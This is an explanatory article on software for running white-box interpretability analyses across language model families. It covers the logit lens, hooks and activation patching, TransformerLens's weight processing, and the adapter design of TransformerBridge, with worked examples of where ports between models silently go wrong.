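# Shared Tools for Running White-Box Analyses Across Language Model Families

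## What a white-box analysis needs from a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Its users see the input and output text. A white-box analysis also reads or changes the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, or the values the model computes as it processes an input. Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes understanding a network as knowing enough about those mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

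Researchers study particular models, which developers soon replace. A result about GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, may not hold for Llama (from Meta), Gemma (Google) or Qwen (Alibaba). Each of these names covers a model family, a group of models with one maker and one basic design. Sharkey and colleagues list work on a broader range of models and families among the field's open problems. If the original researcher wrote the analysis as a script, others can in principle run it on another model and compare the results. In practice the script rarely runs unchanged, because it depends on what the parts of the network are named and how the maker put them together. Making an analysis run on another model is called porting it.

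### The parts of a transformer

The models in these families are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The largest version of GPT-2, for example, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A table, the token embedding, then turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers. That vector passes through 48 layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector.

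This running vector is the residual stream. Each token in the text has one, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Layers pass information to one another only through the stream, which does no processing itself.

A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which are the only components that move information from one token's stream to another's. For example, to continue "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" and not "have", a model needs to bring the singular "report" forward past the plural "Impressionists". Each head multiplies the stream x at every position by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query q = W_Q · x, a key k = W_K · x and a value v = W_V · x. The head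 takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the current token's stream.

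The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward network), which works on one position at a time. In its simplest form, it multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's width. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons.

Before each part, modern models normalize the stream to keep its scale under control. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that Llama 2 uses RMSNorm instead. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

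After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Reading and changing activations

An activation is a value, usually a vector, that the model computes while processing an input. For example, GPT-2's residual stream after the twelfth layer, at the word "Paris", is an activation made up of 1,600 numbers.

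To access an activation, a researcher attaches a hook, a function that receives the activation at a chosen point in the model. PyTorch, the programming library used for most of this research, has hooks built in. If the function returns a new value, that value replaces the activation; if it returns nothing, the run continues unchanged. For example, a hook might set a single MLP neuron to zero so that the researcher can see what the model outputs without it. Some libraries give fixed names to the places where hooks can be attached, which are called hook points.

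Caching means saving activations during a run for later use. The introductory example in the documentation of TransformerLens, an open-source library for this kind of work, runs GPT-2 on the text "Hello World" and gets back the logits and a cache of internal activations. Saving every activation takes little space on a small model, but a large model produces so much data that researchers have to choose in advance what to keep.

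An intervention is any deliberate change to an activation. The most common kind is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". The researcher runs the first prompt, saves the output of one MLP, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the second. If the prediction flips from "Italy" to "France", the MLP's output contained the information that decided the answer. Some researchers instead insert an average over many prompts, zeros, or the result of a run with noise added to the input. Zeros and noise can push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works.

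A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, without changing the model, to predict some property of the input. To probe for sentiment, a researcher collects activations for positive and negative sentences, fits a classifier that separates them along a single direction, and tests it on held-out sentences. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

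### One formula, two programs

The logit lens is about as simple as a white-box analysis gets. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A transformer turns its residual stream into word predictions only once, after the last layer, but the stream has the same width all the way up, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying that last step early:

logits = W_U · norm(h_l)

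Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l at one token, norm is the model's final normalization, and W_U is its unembedding matrix. The formula gives the model's actual output at the last layer, and at earlier layers it gives the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped there.

The results on GPT-2 were readable. Nostalgebraist ran the model on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the top candidate was "oreceptor" in the earlier layers, and in later layers it was the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" partway up, but the model finally predicted a comma instead of the correct "billion". Another test sentence used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word became the top candidate only in the very last layers, which the output alone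 would not have shown.

In code, the analysis needs three things from the model: a place to hook each layer, the final normalization and the unembedding. Most researchers load models through the transformers library of the company Hugging Face, which keeps a separate implementation for each architecture. For GPT-2, the lens looks like this:

```python
layer  = gpt2.transformer.h[l]      # attach a hook here to save h_l
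logits = gpt2.lm_head(gpt2.transformer.ln_f(h_l))
```

And for Llama:

```python
layer  = llama.model.layers[l]      # attach a hook here to save h_l
logits = llama.lm_head(llama.model.norm(h_l))
```

The mathematics is the same for GPT-2 and Llama, but the only module name they share here is `lm_head`, the unembedding, so a script written for GPT-2 stops with an error at the first line on Llama. The normalizations also differ, since GPT-2 uses LayerNorm and Llama uses RMSNorm. This doesn't cause a problem here because the code calls the model's own module, but it would matter if a researcher had written out the LayerNorm formula by hand.

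Layers with matching names can still return their outputs in different formats. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that with version 4.54 of the Hugging Face library, the layers of Llama and Qwen began to return a plain array of activations instead of a tuple (a bundle of items) with that array as its first item. Many existing scripts took the first item of whatever a layer returned. On a plain array, the same instruction selects the activations for only the first text in the batch. Python accepts both, so some experiments went wrong without an error message.

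People have repeatedly ported this formula by hand. In July 2023 Nina Panickssery, in *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, applied it to Llama 2 and extended it to the outputs of the attention and MLP parts within each layer. She found most layers interpretable, except for a few early ones. Less than two years later Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, judged the existing implementations too closely tied to GPT-2 and early Llama models. Wang built another version for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, partly from Panickssery's code.

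### What has to carry over

For a port to work, four things have to carry over to the new model. One is the address of each activation, which is the name and format the code uses to find it. This is the problem in the two programs above, and most of the shared software exists to solve it. TransformerLens began by rewriting each model in a common form, so that each activation has the same name in every model. nnsight, a library from a group led at Northeastern University, leaves the Hugging Face model as it is and lets the researcher reach any module under its original name. Dumas's nnterp is built on nnsight and adds common names by mapping each architecture's terms to a shared set. According to Dumas, rewriting models, as TransformerLens did, takes manual work for each architecture and can introduce small numerical differences, while wrapping them, as nnsight does, preserves their exact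 behaviour but also keeps their inconsistent naming.

The activation at that address must also mean the same thing across models, and software helps much less with this. Nostalgebraist noticed early on that the logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector at every layer. All the information would still be there, but multiplying by the unembedding, as the logit lens does, would produce nonsense. GPT-2 probably avoids this because each layer only adds to the stream, which makes it easy for training to keep one coordinate system throughout. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other open models, even though the code ran and read activations from the right address.

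A wrong component name usually stops the program, but if a component's meaning differs between models, the program usually still runs and produces a plausible-looking chart. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that outputs have the expected shape, that attention weights sum to one and that interventions affect the output. These checks are useful, but a model could pass them all and still yield gibberish under the logit lens. Matching meaning across models is harder for smaller parts such as neurons and attention heads. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers. "Layer 5, head 3" names a position in the architecture, so nobody should expect the head there to do the same job in two models.

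Many analyses also have trained parts, which are specific to the model that supplied the training data. A sentiment probe for the largest GPT-2 is a direction in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so it does not fit a model with a wider stream. It would fit a different model of the same width, but the direction would most likely be meaningless there, since nothing in training gives two models the same coordinates. The tuned lens of Belrose, Furman and colleagues makes the logit lens's readings more meaningful by learning a transformation for the activations at each layer, but someone must train these transformations again for every model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, must also be trained for each model. Training them well takes enough compute that researchers often rely on released suites such as Google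 DeepMind's Gemma Scope, which cover particular models.

A white-box analysis requires access to the model's weights, or to a machine that holds them and will run the analysis. Anyone can download open weights, so the obstacle there is hardware. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with NDIF, a remote service that hosts large open models and runs users' nnsight code on them. Tools built on inference engines, which are software for running large models fast, address the related problem of speed. When the weights are closed, the developer offers only inputs and outputs. Outsiders then cannot compute even the logit lens, because it requires h_l, which stays on the developer's servers.

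### From hand-written hooks to TransformerLens

Early work on small models used PyTorch hooks directly, typically in a notebook, with code written for each model. This stopped working when models outgrew a single machine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into the problem early and built an internal tool called Garcon, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described in *Garcon* (December 2021).

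Garcon loaded a model onto a server, across as many processors as the model needed, and researchers connected to it from their notebooks. The model exposed named hook points, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`, which Garcon called "probe points" although they are unrelated to linear probes. A researcher wrote a small function to save or replace the activation at one of these points, and Garcon sent the function to the server and ran it there. Researchers could therefore process millions of texts and keep only a summary, such as the ten inputs that most strongly activated each neuron, without moving the full activations across the network.

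Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems, and the team came to use it for essentially all its interpretability work. The team had built it for large models, but Elhage and colleagues found that the consistent interface helped even with models small enough for a notebook. The design was public, but outsiders could not use the tool because it depended closely on Anthropic's own model code and infrastructure.

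Neel Nanda, who co-authored Garcon, later left Anthropic for independent research. He writes in the TransformerLens documentation that he found plenty of good open software for using and training models but very little for examining their insides. He wrote his own library, EasyTransformer, which was later renamed TransformerLens. Its core features borrow heavily from Garcon's interface. According to the project's *Getting Started* page, interpretability code would "just work" on another model once the user changed the model's name in a single line. Nanda conceded there that this made the code behind the models hard to read, and he advised newcomers to begin with a separate, minimal version of GPT-2 that used the same activation names.

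## Rewriting every model in one common form: the original TransformerLens

The original TransformerLens can use the same names for every model because it runs them all in its own transformer, a Python class called HookedTransformer, instead of using the Hugging Face versions. When it loads GPT-2 or Llama, it converts the model's weights and copies them into this class.

Besides providing shared names, rewriting the models gave researchers access to many activations computed inside a module. A PyTorch hook attaches to a module, such as a layer, and gives access only to its inputs and outputs. The maker's code may never return intermediate results such as a head's attention pattern (the weights it gives to the current and earlier tokens). HookedTransformer passes each such value through a hook point, a small module that returns its input unchanged unless someone has attached a function to it.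 Placing hook points in the middle of a calculation requires control over the model's code, so the library needed its own.

### From a model name to hook points

A researcher loads a model with one call, such as `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")`. According to the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the call first looks up the model's official Hugging Face name and builds a configuration, a list of settings that includes the number of layers and heads, the width of the residual stream, the type of normalization and how the model represents token order.

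The library then fetches the weights and converts them to its own names and shapes. Each architecture needs its own conversion code. GPT-2, for instance, stores a layer's query, key and value matrices side by side in one array, whereas HookedTransformer uses three arrays, `W_Q`, `W_K` and `W_V`, with a separate slice for each head. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, a stream of 768 numbers and queries of 64 numbers, so each layer's `W_Q` becomes an array of 12 × 768 × 64.

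Next, the library builds an empty HookedTransformer from the configuration, whose settings determine which variant of each part it uses. The single implementation therefore has many options, and a model with a new kind of part needs a new option. The library names each hook point for its place in the model, so the names are the same across model families. For example, the residual stream entering the first layer is `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, and that layer's attention pattern is `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`. Finally, the library processes the converted weights and loads them.

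### Running the model with a cache or with hooks

Most analyses use two methods. The first, `run_with_cache`, saves the activation at every hook point during a run and returns the activations with the output. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda runs GPT-2 Small on a sentence of 33 tokens and looks up the first layer's attention pattern in the cache. The pattern is a 12 × 33 × 33 array, with one weight for each head and each pair of tokens. To save memory, users can list the hook points they want and stop the run after a given layer.

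The other method, `run_with_hooks`, takes the names of hook points with a function for each, and attaches the functions for a single run. This code, adapted from the notebook, removes one head's values in the first layer:

```python
def remove_head(value, hook):
    value[:, :, 8, :] = 0.0        # text, token, head, entry
    return value

loss = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, return_type="loss",
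    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.attn.hook_v", remove_head)])
```

The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token, rose from 3.999 to 5.453. (The notebook's text refers to head 7, but its code removes head 8.)

Activation patching combines the two methods. Nanda's example is a sentence about John and Mary at a store that ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", and the next word should be "John". The corrupted version changes the giver to John, so the answer becomes "Mary". The logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary" was 4.276 on the original sentence and −2.738 on the corrupted one. Nanda cached the residual stream from the original run, copied it into the corrupted run at one layer and one token at a time, and measured how much of the original logit difference each copy restored. In the early layers, patching had an effect only at the position of the changed name. Attention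 heads in layers 7 and 8 then moved the information to the final token, where the model used it to predict the answer.

### The default weight processing

By default, `from_pretrained` also rewrites the weights before loading them. The changes make it easier to work out what each component contributed, and they leave the model's predicted probabilities the same apart from rounding. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can multiply one component's output by the unembedding to see how far it pushed the model towards a particular word, a technique known as direct logit attribution. Learned scales and constants elsewhere in the model complicate this calculation, so the processing moves them to where they don't interfere with it. The library's developers derive each step in the documentation's *further comments*.

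Folding LayerNorm removes its learned scale γ and shift β. Let x̂ stand for the stream after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. LayerNorm then returns γ ⊙ x̂ + β, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The next operation is always linear, with some weights W and bias b, so the two can merge:

W · (γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W · diag(γ)) · x̂ + (W · β + b)

Here diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal. The library multiplies each column of W by the matching entry of γ, adds W · β to the bias, and leaves LayerNorm with only the subtraction and the division.

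For example, a stream with just two entries, (3, 1), has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so x̂ is (1, −1). If γ is (2, 0.5) and β is (0, 1), LayerNorm returns (2, 0.5), and a neuron with weights (3, 4) and no bias receives 3 × 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 8. After folding, the neuron has weights (6, 2) and a bias of 4, and it receives 6 − 2 + 4 = 8. The entries of x̂ always sum to zero, so the library also subtracts the average from the folded weights. The weights become (2, −2), and the neuron still receives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8.

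The division by the standard deviation can't be folded, because it depends on the input. According to *further comments*, researchers can mostly treat it as a constant, since one factor applies to the whole stream at each token. The approximation needs more care when the components under study make up a large part of the stream.

Centring the writing weights changes every matrix and bias that adds to the stream: the token and position embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. The library subtracts the mean from each vector they can add, so the stream always has a mean of zero. This doesn't change GPT-2's output because every component reads the stream through a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean anyway. For example, LayerNorm turns both (3, 1) and (13, 11) into (1, −1), because the second is the first with 10 added to each entry.

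Centring the unembedding relies on the softmax. If every logit z_i rises by the same constant c, the probabilities stay the same, because the factor e^c cancels:

e^(z_i + c) / Σ_j e^(z_j + c) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The library subtracts the average over the vocabulary from W_U, so the logits at each position average to zero. A component that raised all the logits equally, which has no effect on the prediction, no longer appears to contribute anything.

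The last step concerns value biases, the constant b_V that many models add to each head's values. A head computes a weighted sum of the values v_j, with attention weights a_j that sum to 1:

Σ_j a_j (v_j + b_V) = Σ_j a_j v_j + b_V

An attention head's value bias, b_V, adds the same vector to the output wherever the head attends, so we can't learn anything from it about what the head is doing. TransformerLens multiplies b_V by the head's output matrix W_O, adds the result to the attention layer's output bias, and sets b_V to zero.

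The final probabilities survive all four steps, but many of the activations along the way do not:

| Step | Activations that change | Activations that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fold LayerNorm | The output of each LayerNorm | The residual stream, queries, keys, values and neurons |
| Centre the writing weights | The residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs, which lose their mean | Queries, keys, values and neurons |
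| Centre the unembedding | The logits, which all shift equally at a given position | Everything before the logits |
| Fold value biases | Each head's values and separate output | The combined output of the attention layer |

The processing can also change the result of an intervention. When Nanda set a head's values to zero, he removed only the part that depends on the text, because the processing had already moved the constant part to the layer's output bias. The same code on unprocessed GPT-2 would remove both parts, so the loss could differ.

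### Why centring fails under RMSNorm

Llama and Mistral models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. The two example streams, which LayerNorm cannot tell apart, then give different results:

| Stream | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (1.34, 0.45) |
| (13, 11) | (1, −1) | (1.08, 0.91) |

RMSNorm divides (3, 1) by its root mean square, √((9 + 1) / 2), or about 2.24, which gives (1.34, 0.45). It divides (13, 11) by about 12.04, which gives (1.08, 0.91). Centring the writing weights would turn both streams into (1, −1), which RMSNorm leaves unchanged. The next component would then receive (1, −1) in both cases, which would change what the model computes. In an RMSNorm model, later layers can use the mean of the stream.

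The conversion does work in the other direction, from LayerNorm to RMSNorm. Once the weights that write to the residual stream are centred, the mean LayerNorm subtracts is already zero, so it gives the same result as RMSNorm. In *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) use this to make networks faster by moving the subtraction into the preceding linear layers and replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which takes less computation.

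TransformerLens therefore processes RMSNorm models only in part. It folds in the scale γ, but RMSNorm has no shift to fold. The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* specifies that folded weights should not be centred for these models, and the library also skips centring the writing weights. The steps for the unembedding and the value biases still apply, since they depend on the softmax and not on the normalization. However, the library skips the unembedding step in models that cap their logits with a non-linear function, because adding a constant before the cap changes the probabilities.

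As a result, the same default call prepares GPT-2 and Llama differently. At `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre`, GPT-2's residual stream has a mean of zero, while Llama's keeps its original mean. This difference affects comparisons of the stream's length between the two models, and it is easy to miss because the hook point has the same name in both.

### Sharing probes and SAEs

The processing matters most when one researcher trains a probe or an SAE and another uses it. Suppose a probe takes the dot product of the stream h with a direction p and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Centring the stream lowers the result by the mean of h times the sum of p's entries. For example, with p = (1, 0) and a threshold of 2, the raw stream (3, 1) scores 3 and passes, but its centred version (1, −1) scores 1 and fails. Adjusting the threshold doesn't fix the problem, because the mean of h varies from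 token to token.

A probe trained on centred activations is easy to adapt, because subtracting the average of p's entries from each entry makes the probe ignore the mean. In the example, p becomes (0.5, −0.5) and scores 1 on both versions of the stream. A probe trained on raw activations may have learned to rely on the mean, in which case it can't be adapted this way. In a LayerNorm model, that probe would be using information that the model never uses, which is an argument for centring.

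SAEs have the same problem on a larger scale, because an SAE compares the activation with thousands of directions at once and then tries to rebuild it. The instructions for the SAEs that OpenAI released for GPT-2 Small address this directly. They load the model with one default switched off:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2", center_writing_weights=False)
```

These SAEs cover the residual stream, the attention and MLP outputs, and the MLP neurons. Of the default steps, only centring the weights that write to the residual stream changes any of these activations, so the others can safely stay on.

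The setting is easy to lose when someone repackages the SAEs. *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs*, on Hugging Face, offers some of the same SAEs in another format, and its example code loads GPT-2 with the default processing. This probably does little harm, because OpenAI's SAEs subtract the mean from each activation before encoding it. An SAE without that step would receive inputs unlike those it was trained on, and its latents could be wrong without any error message.

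SAELens is a library for training and loading SAEs. Its guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, recommends that users generally switch off the centring of writing weights when they train an SAE. The Tuned Lens tutorial switches off LayerNorm folding by loading GPT-2 with `fold_ln=False`, because the lens applies the final LayerNorm itself and so needs an unembedding that doesn't already include it.

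Anyone who shares a probe or an SAE therefore needs to publish the loading options along with the model's name and the hook point. SAELens makes this fairly easy because its training configuration includes the loading options, and it saves the settings in a file with each SAE. The alternative is to avoid processing. TransformerLens' reference page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* lists a second loading function, `from_pretrained_no_processing`, which turns off every processing step but keeps the shared names and hook points.

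### The case for and against rewriting

The main benefit of the design is that researchers can write an analysis while knowing little about the model. Nanda's demo includes a test for induction heads, which continue repeated text by attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. The test feeds the model 50 random tokens twice in a row. During the second half, an induction head should attend to the token 49 places back, so a short function attached to every attention pattern measures the average attention at that distance. The function relies on one hook name and one array format, which are the same in every model that HookedTransformer supports.

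The drawbacks fall mainly on the library's maintainers. Jonah Larson, who became the primary maintainer in February 2026, calls the single implementation "a beautiful design in theory" in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), but describes adding new models as the biggest problem of versions 1 and 2. Every architecture took substantial work to fit into the shared code, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could be a hidden bug. Support for new models fell behind the field, and requests for missing ones piled up. When version 2.0 came out, the library covered roughly two dozen model families.

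TransformerLens' *Releases* shows that some models still needed fixes after the library began supporting them. Llama 3.3 was added in version 2.11, but its 70-billion-parameter model needed a compatibility fix in version 2.15, and version 2.15.1 corrected how the library handled token positions in Llama models. Versions 2.9 and 2.10 made a number of existing models behave more like the originals, which means that people who had used earlier versions were studying slightly different models from the ones they named.

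Small differences between the original and rewritten models are hard to judge because computers round numbers. Two correct programs can disagree in the last digits just because they add the same numbers in a different order, and these errors build up over dozens of layers. The developers' guide, TransformerLens' *Contributing*, suggests running both versions again in 64-bit precision. If the difference shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, it came from rounding, and if it stays the same size, there is a bug. The default processing complicates this comparison because it changes many activations on purpose. It also works best in 32-bit precision, and the library warns users who fold LayerNorm at lower precision. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, twice as much as in the 16-bit formats common for large models.

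A single implementation works well for GPT-2 and similar models, which need little extra code that many analyses can share. It becomes less attractive with each model family that introduces a new part, because the maintainers have to rebuild that part before anyone can study those models. They now recommend TransformerBridge, which wraps the original Hugging Face model instead of reimplementing it. HookedTransformer still works in version 3, but according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the next major version will drop it.

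## Wrapping the original model with adapters and common names

TransformerBridge was released with TransformerLens 3.0 on 17 April 2026. It runs the original Hugging Face model and maps the library's shared names to the model's modules, so `blocks.5.mlp` refers to the corresponding module in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma. Each architecture needs an adapter, a Python class that records which original module belongs to each shared name. According to Larson, one adapter per architecture replaces one implementation per model. Writing an adapter is usually much less work than rebuilding a model, and there are fewer places to introduce errors because the original code still does most of the computing.

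### Inside an adapter

The loading call, `boot_transformers`, reads the name of the model's architecture class, such as `LlamaForCausalLM`, from its configuration file on Hugging Face. The library then looks up the adapter registered under that name. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how other packages can register their own adapters, so a laboratory could wrap an unpublished model without changing the library. The project's funding page, Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, mentions research in closed environments like this as one of the aims.

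Every adapter has three parts, which TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* sets out with GPT-2 and Llama as examples.

Each adapter begins with configuration attributes, which record facts about the model's design that the rest of the library needs. GPT-2's adapter sets the normalization type to `LN` and the position type to `standard`, because GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream at the start. Llama's adapter sets them to `RMS` and `rotary`. A rotary model rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, rather than adding a position vector to the stream. Llama's adapter also marks the MLP as gated, which means that a third matrix produces values that multiply the MLP's other hidden values entry by entry. In many recent models, several query heads share one key and value head, so the adapter must record both head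 counts.

The component mapping is the longest part. It pairs each shared name with the path of a Hugging Face module:

| Shared name | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| `embed` | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` |
| `pos_embed` or `rotary_emb` | `transformer.wpe` | `model.rotary_emb` |
| `blocks` | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` |
| `ln1`, in each block | `ln_1` | `input_layernorm` |
| `attn` | `attn` | `self_attn` |
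| `attn.q`, `attn.k`, `attn.v` | `c_attn`, for all three | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` |
| `attn.o` | `c_proj` | `o_proj` |
| `ln2` | `ln_2` | `post_attention_layernorm` |
| `mlp.gate` | none | `gate_proj` |
| `mlp.in` | `c_fc` | `up_proj` |
| `mlp.out` | `c_proj` | `down_proj` |
| `ln_final` | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` |
| `unembed` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

GPT-2 uses the name `c_proj` twice in every layer, but the mapping is nested, so the adapter can tell the attention's `c_proj` from the MLP's. The name `post_attention_layernorm` is harder to map because the module normalizes the MLP's input in Llama but the attention output in Gemma 2, before that output is added to the residual stream. Anyone writing an adapter therefore has to read the model's code as well as its list of modules.

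Each entry also specifies a type of wrapper, which determines the hook points. GPT-2 and Llama need different attention wrappers because GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values with a single matrix, while Llama uses three separate modules. In GPT-2 Small, `c_attn` turns a vector of 768 numbers into one of 2,304, which contains the queries for all 12 heads, then the keys, then the values. The wrapper splits this vector into those three parts, each with 12 heads of 64 numbers, and gives each part its own hook points. In both models, a researcher can read the first block's queries at `blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out`.

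Finally, the weight conversions rearrange the matrices into the shapes that TransformerLens users expect. For Llama's queries the rule is `(n h) m -> n m h`, where n is the number of heads, h the size of each head and m the width of the stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads of size 128 and a stream width of 4,096, so its 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix becomes a 32 × 4,096 × 128 array. It has only 8 key heads, so its 1,024 × 4,096 key matrix becomes 8 × 4,096 × 128. If an adapter used the query head count for the keys by mistake, the 1,024 rows would still divide evenly into 32 heads of size 32, and the program would keep running with meaningless heads. GPT-2 needs a custom rule that splits the combined matrix first.

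With an adapter in place, the two logit lens programs for GPT-2 and Llama become one:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
h_l  = cache[f"blocks.{l}.hook_out"]       # stream after layer l
lens = model.unembed(model.ln_final(h_l))
```

### Old and new hook names

The bridge gives each wrapped module a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`. The residual stream entering the first layer, formerly `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. An alias layer translates the old names, but the TransformerLens documentation is inconsistent about when it applies. According to the migration guide, the old names work on every bridge, but according to *The Hook System*, they require compatibility mode, which also processes the weights by default. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)` is safe in either case because it turns on the aliases without changing the weights.

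The documentation also contains an error that could spoil an experiment. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`, which are different quantities. If the stream entering a layer is (3, 1) and the attention heads add (2, 0), then `hook_attn_out` is (2, 0) and `hook_resid_mid`, the stream after attention, is (5, 1).

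In the code of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*, `hook_attn_out` points to `attn.hook_out`, but `hook_resid_mid` points to `ln2.hook_in`, the input to the second normalization. Old scripts that use these aliases therefore get the right activation. Someone who updates a script by hand from the structure page would get the wrong one and see no error, because both arrays have the same shape.

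Adapters can also redirect an alias. For instance, if a model normalizes the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, the adapter can point `hook_attn_out` to the normalized version, since that is what gets added.

### The parts that the bridge still recomputes

Attention scores and patterns are computed inside a module, so wrapping the module does not expose them. The bridge gets them partly by making Hugging Face use its "eager" implementation of attention, which works step by step. The usual default is faster but never stores the full pattern. According to the TransformerLens source code, the two implementations' results differ by about 0.001 in 32-bit precision because they order the operations differently. A fair comparison with the Hugging Face model therefore requires loading that model in eager mode too.

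For many architectures, the bridge recomputes attention in its own code, using the original weights. This brings back some of the risk that wrapping was meant to remove. The TransformerLens commit log records one such error with Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 model family. Rotary embeddings rotate the entries of a query in pairs. In a query with four entries, Llama pairs the first with the third and the second with the fourth, while ERNIE pairs neighbours. The bridge applied Llama's rule to ERNIE, and its logits differed from the original's by up to 13.6, where a change of that size in one logit multiplies the token's odds by about 800,000.

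The developers fixed this in the same change that added the ERNIE adapter. They found a similar problem with BitNet, a Microsoft model that has an extra normalization inside attention. Until they added that normalization to the recomputation, the logits were off by hundreds.

Some models, such as Llama 4, differ so much from the standard design that the adapter uses Hugging Face's code for the entire attention computation. The result therefore matches the original, but researchers may have fewer places to intervene between the queries and the output.

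### Raw weights by default

HookedTransformer folded and centred the weights by default. The bridge leaves them unchanged, so users can check its outputs directly against Hugging Face's. Centring the unembedding, for example, would shift the logits while preserving the probabilities.

Processing can also cause problems in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. A rounding difference can change which experts are chosen, and the results then diverge much more. For Mixtral in half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports errors in the logits with a standard deviation of about 0.002, and suggests skipping the processing. In a few models, such as BitNet, some of the steps don't work.

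Researchers who want the old behaviour have to ask for it:

```python
# TransformerLens 2
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")

# TransformerLens 3, with the old processing
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The last line is easy to forget, and a script usually runs without it, but an SAE trained on GPT-2's centred stream would then receive the raw stream.

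TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends compatibility mode for the logit lens and direct logit attribution. I think whether the logit lens needs it depends on the code. The three-line version above is correct on raw weights because it applies the model's own final normalization. A script that normalizes the residual stream by hand and multiplies by W_U needs the folded weights, because the raw W_U doesn't include the learned scale.

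Most other code carries over, including `run_with_cache`, `run_with_hooks` and the shapes of the attention weights. Short model names such as `gpt2` still work but trigger a warning. Version 3.0 dropped the options for spreading a model over several processors and changing its context length, but the developers had restored both by June 2026. Projects that need no new models can stay on HookedTransformer for now. However, the TransformerLens contributing guide warns that the developers have switched off HookedTransformer's acceptance tests because of a fault in the test system, so changes to the class get almost no acceptance testing.

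### Loadable and verified models

At release, TransformerBridge supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models. By September 2026, the TransformerLens repository page, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, listed support for more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families.

These totals count models that the library should be able to load. A program scans Hugging Face, by default for models with at least 500 downloads. According to TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper*, it lists a model if the model's architecture class matches an adapter. Thousands of fine-tuned versions of Llama can therefore be listed without anyone having run them.

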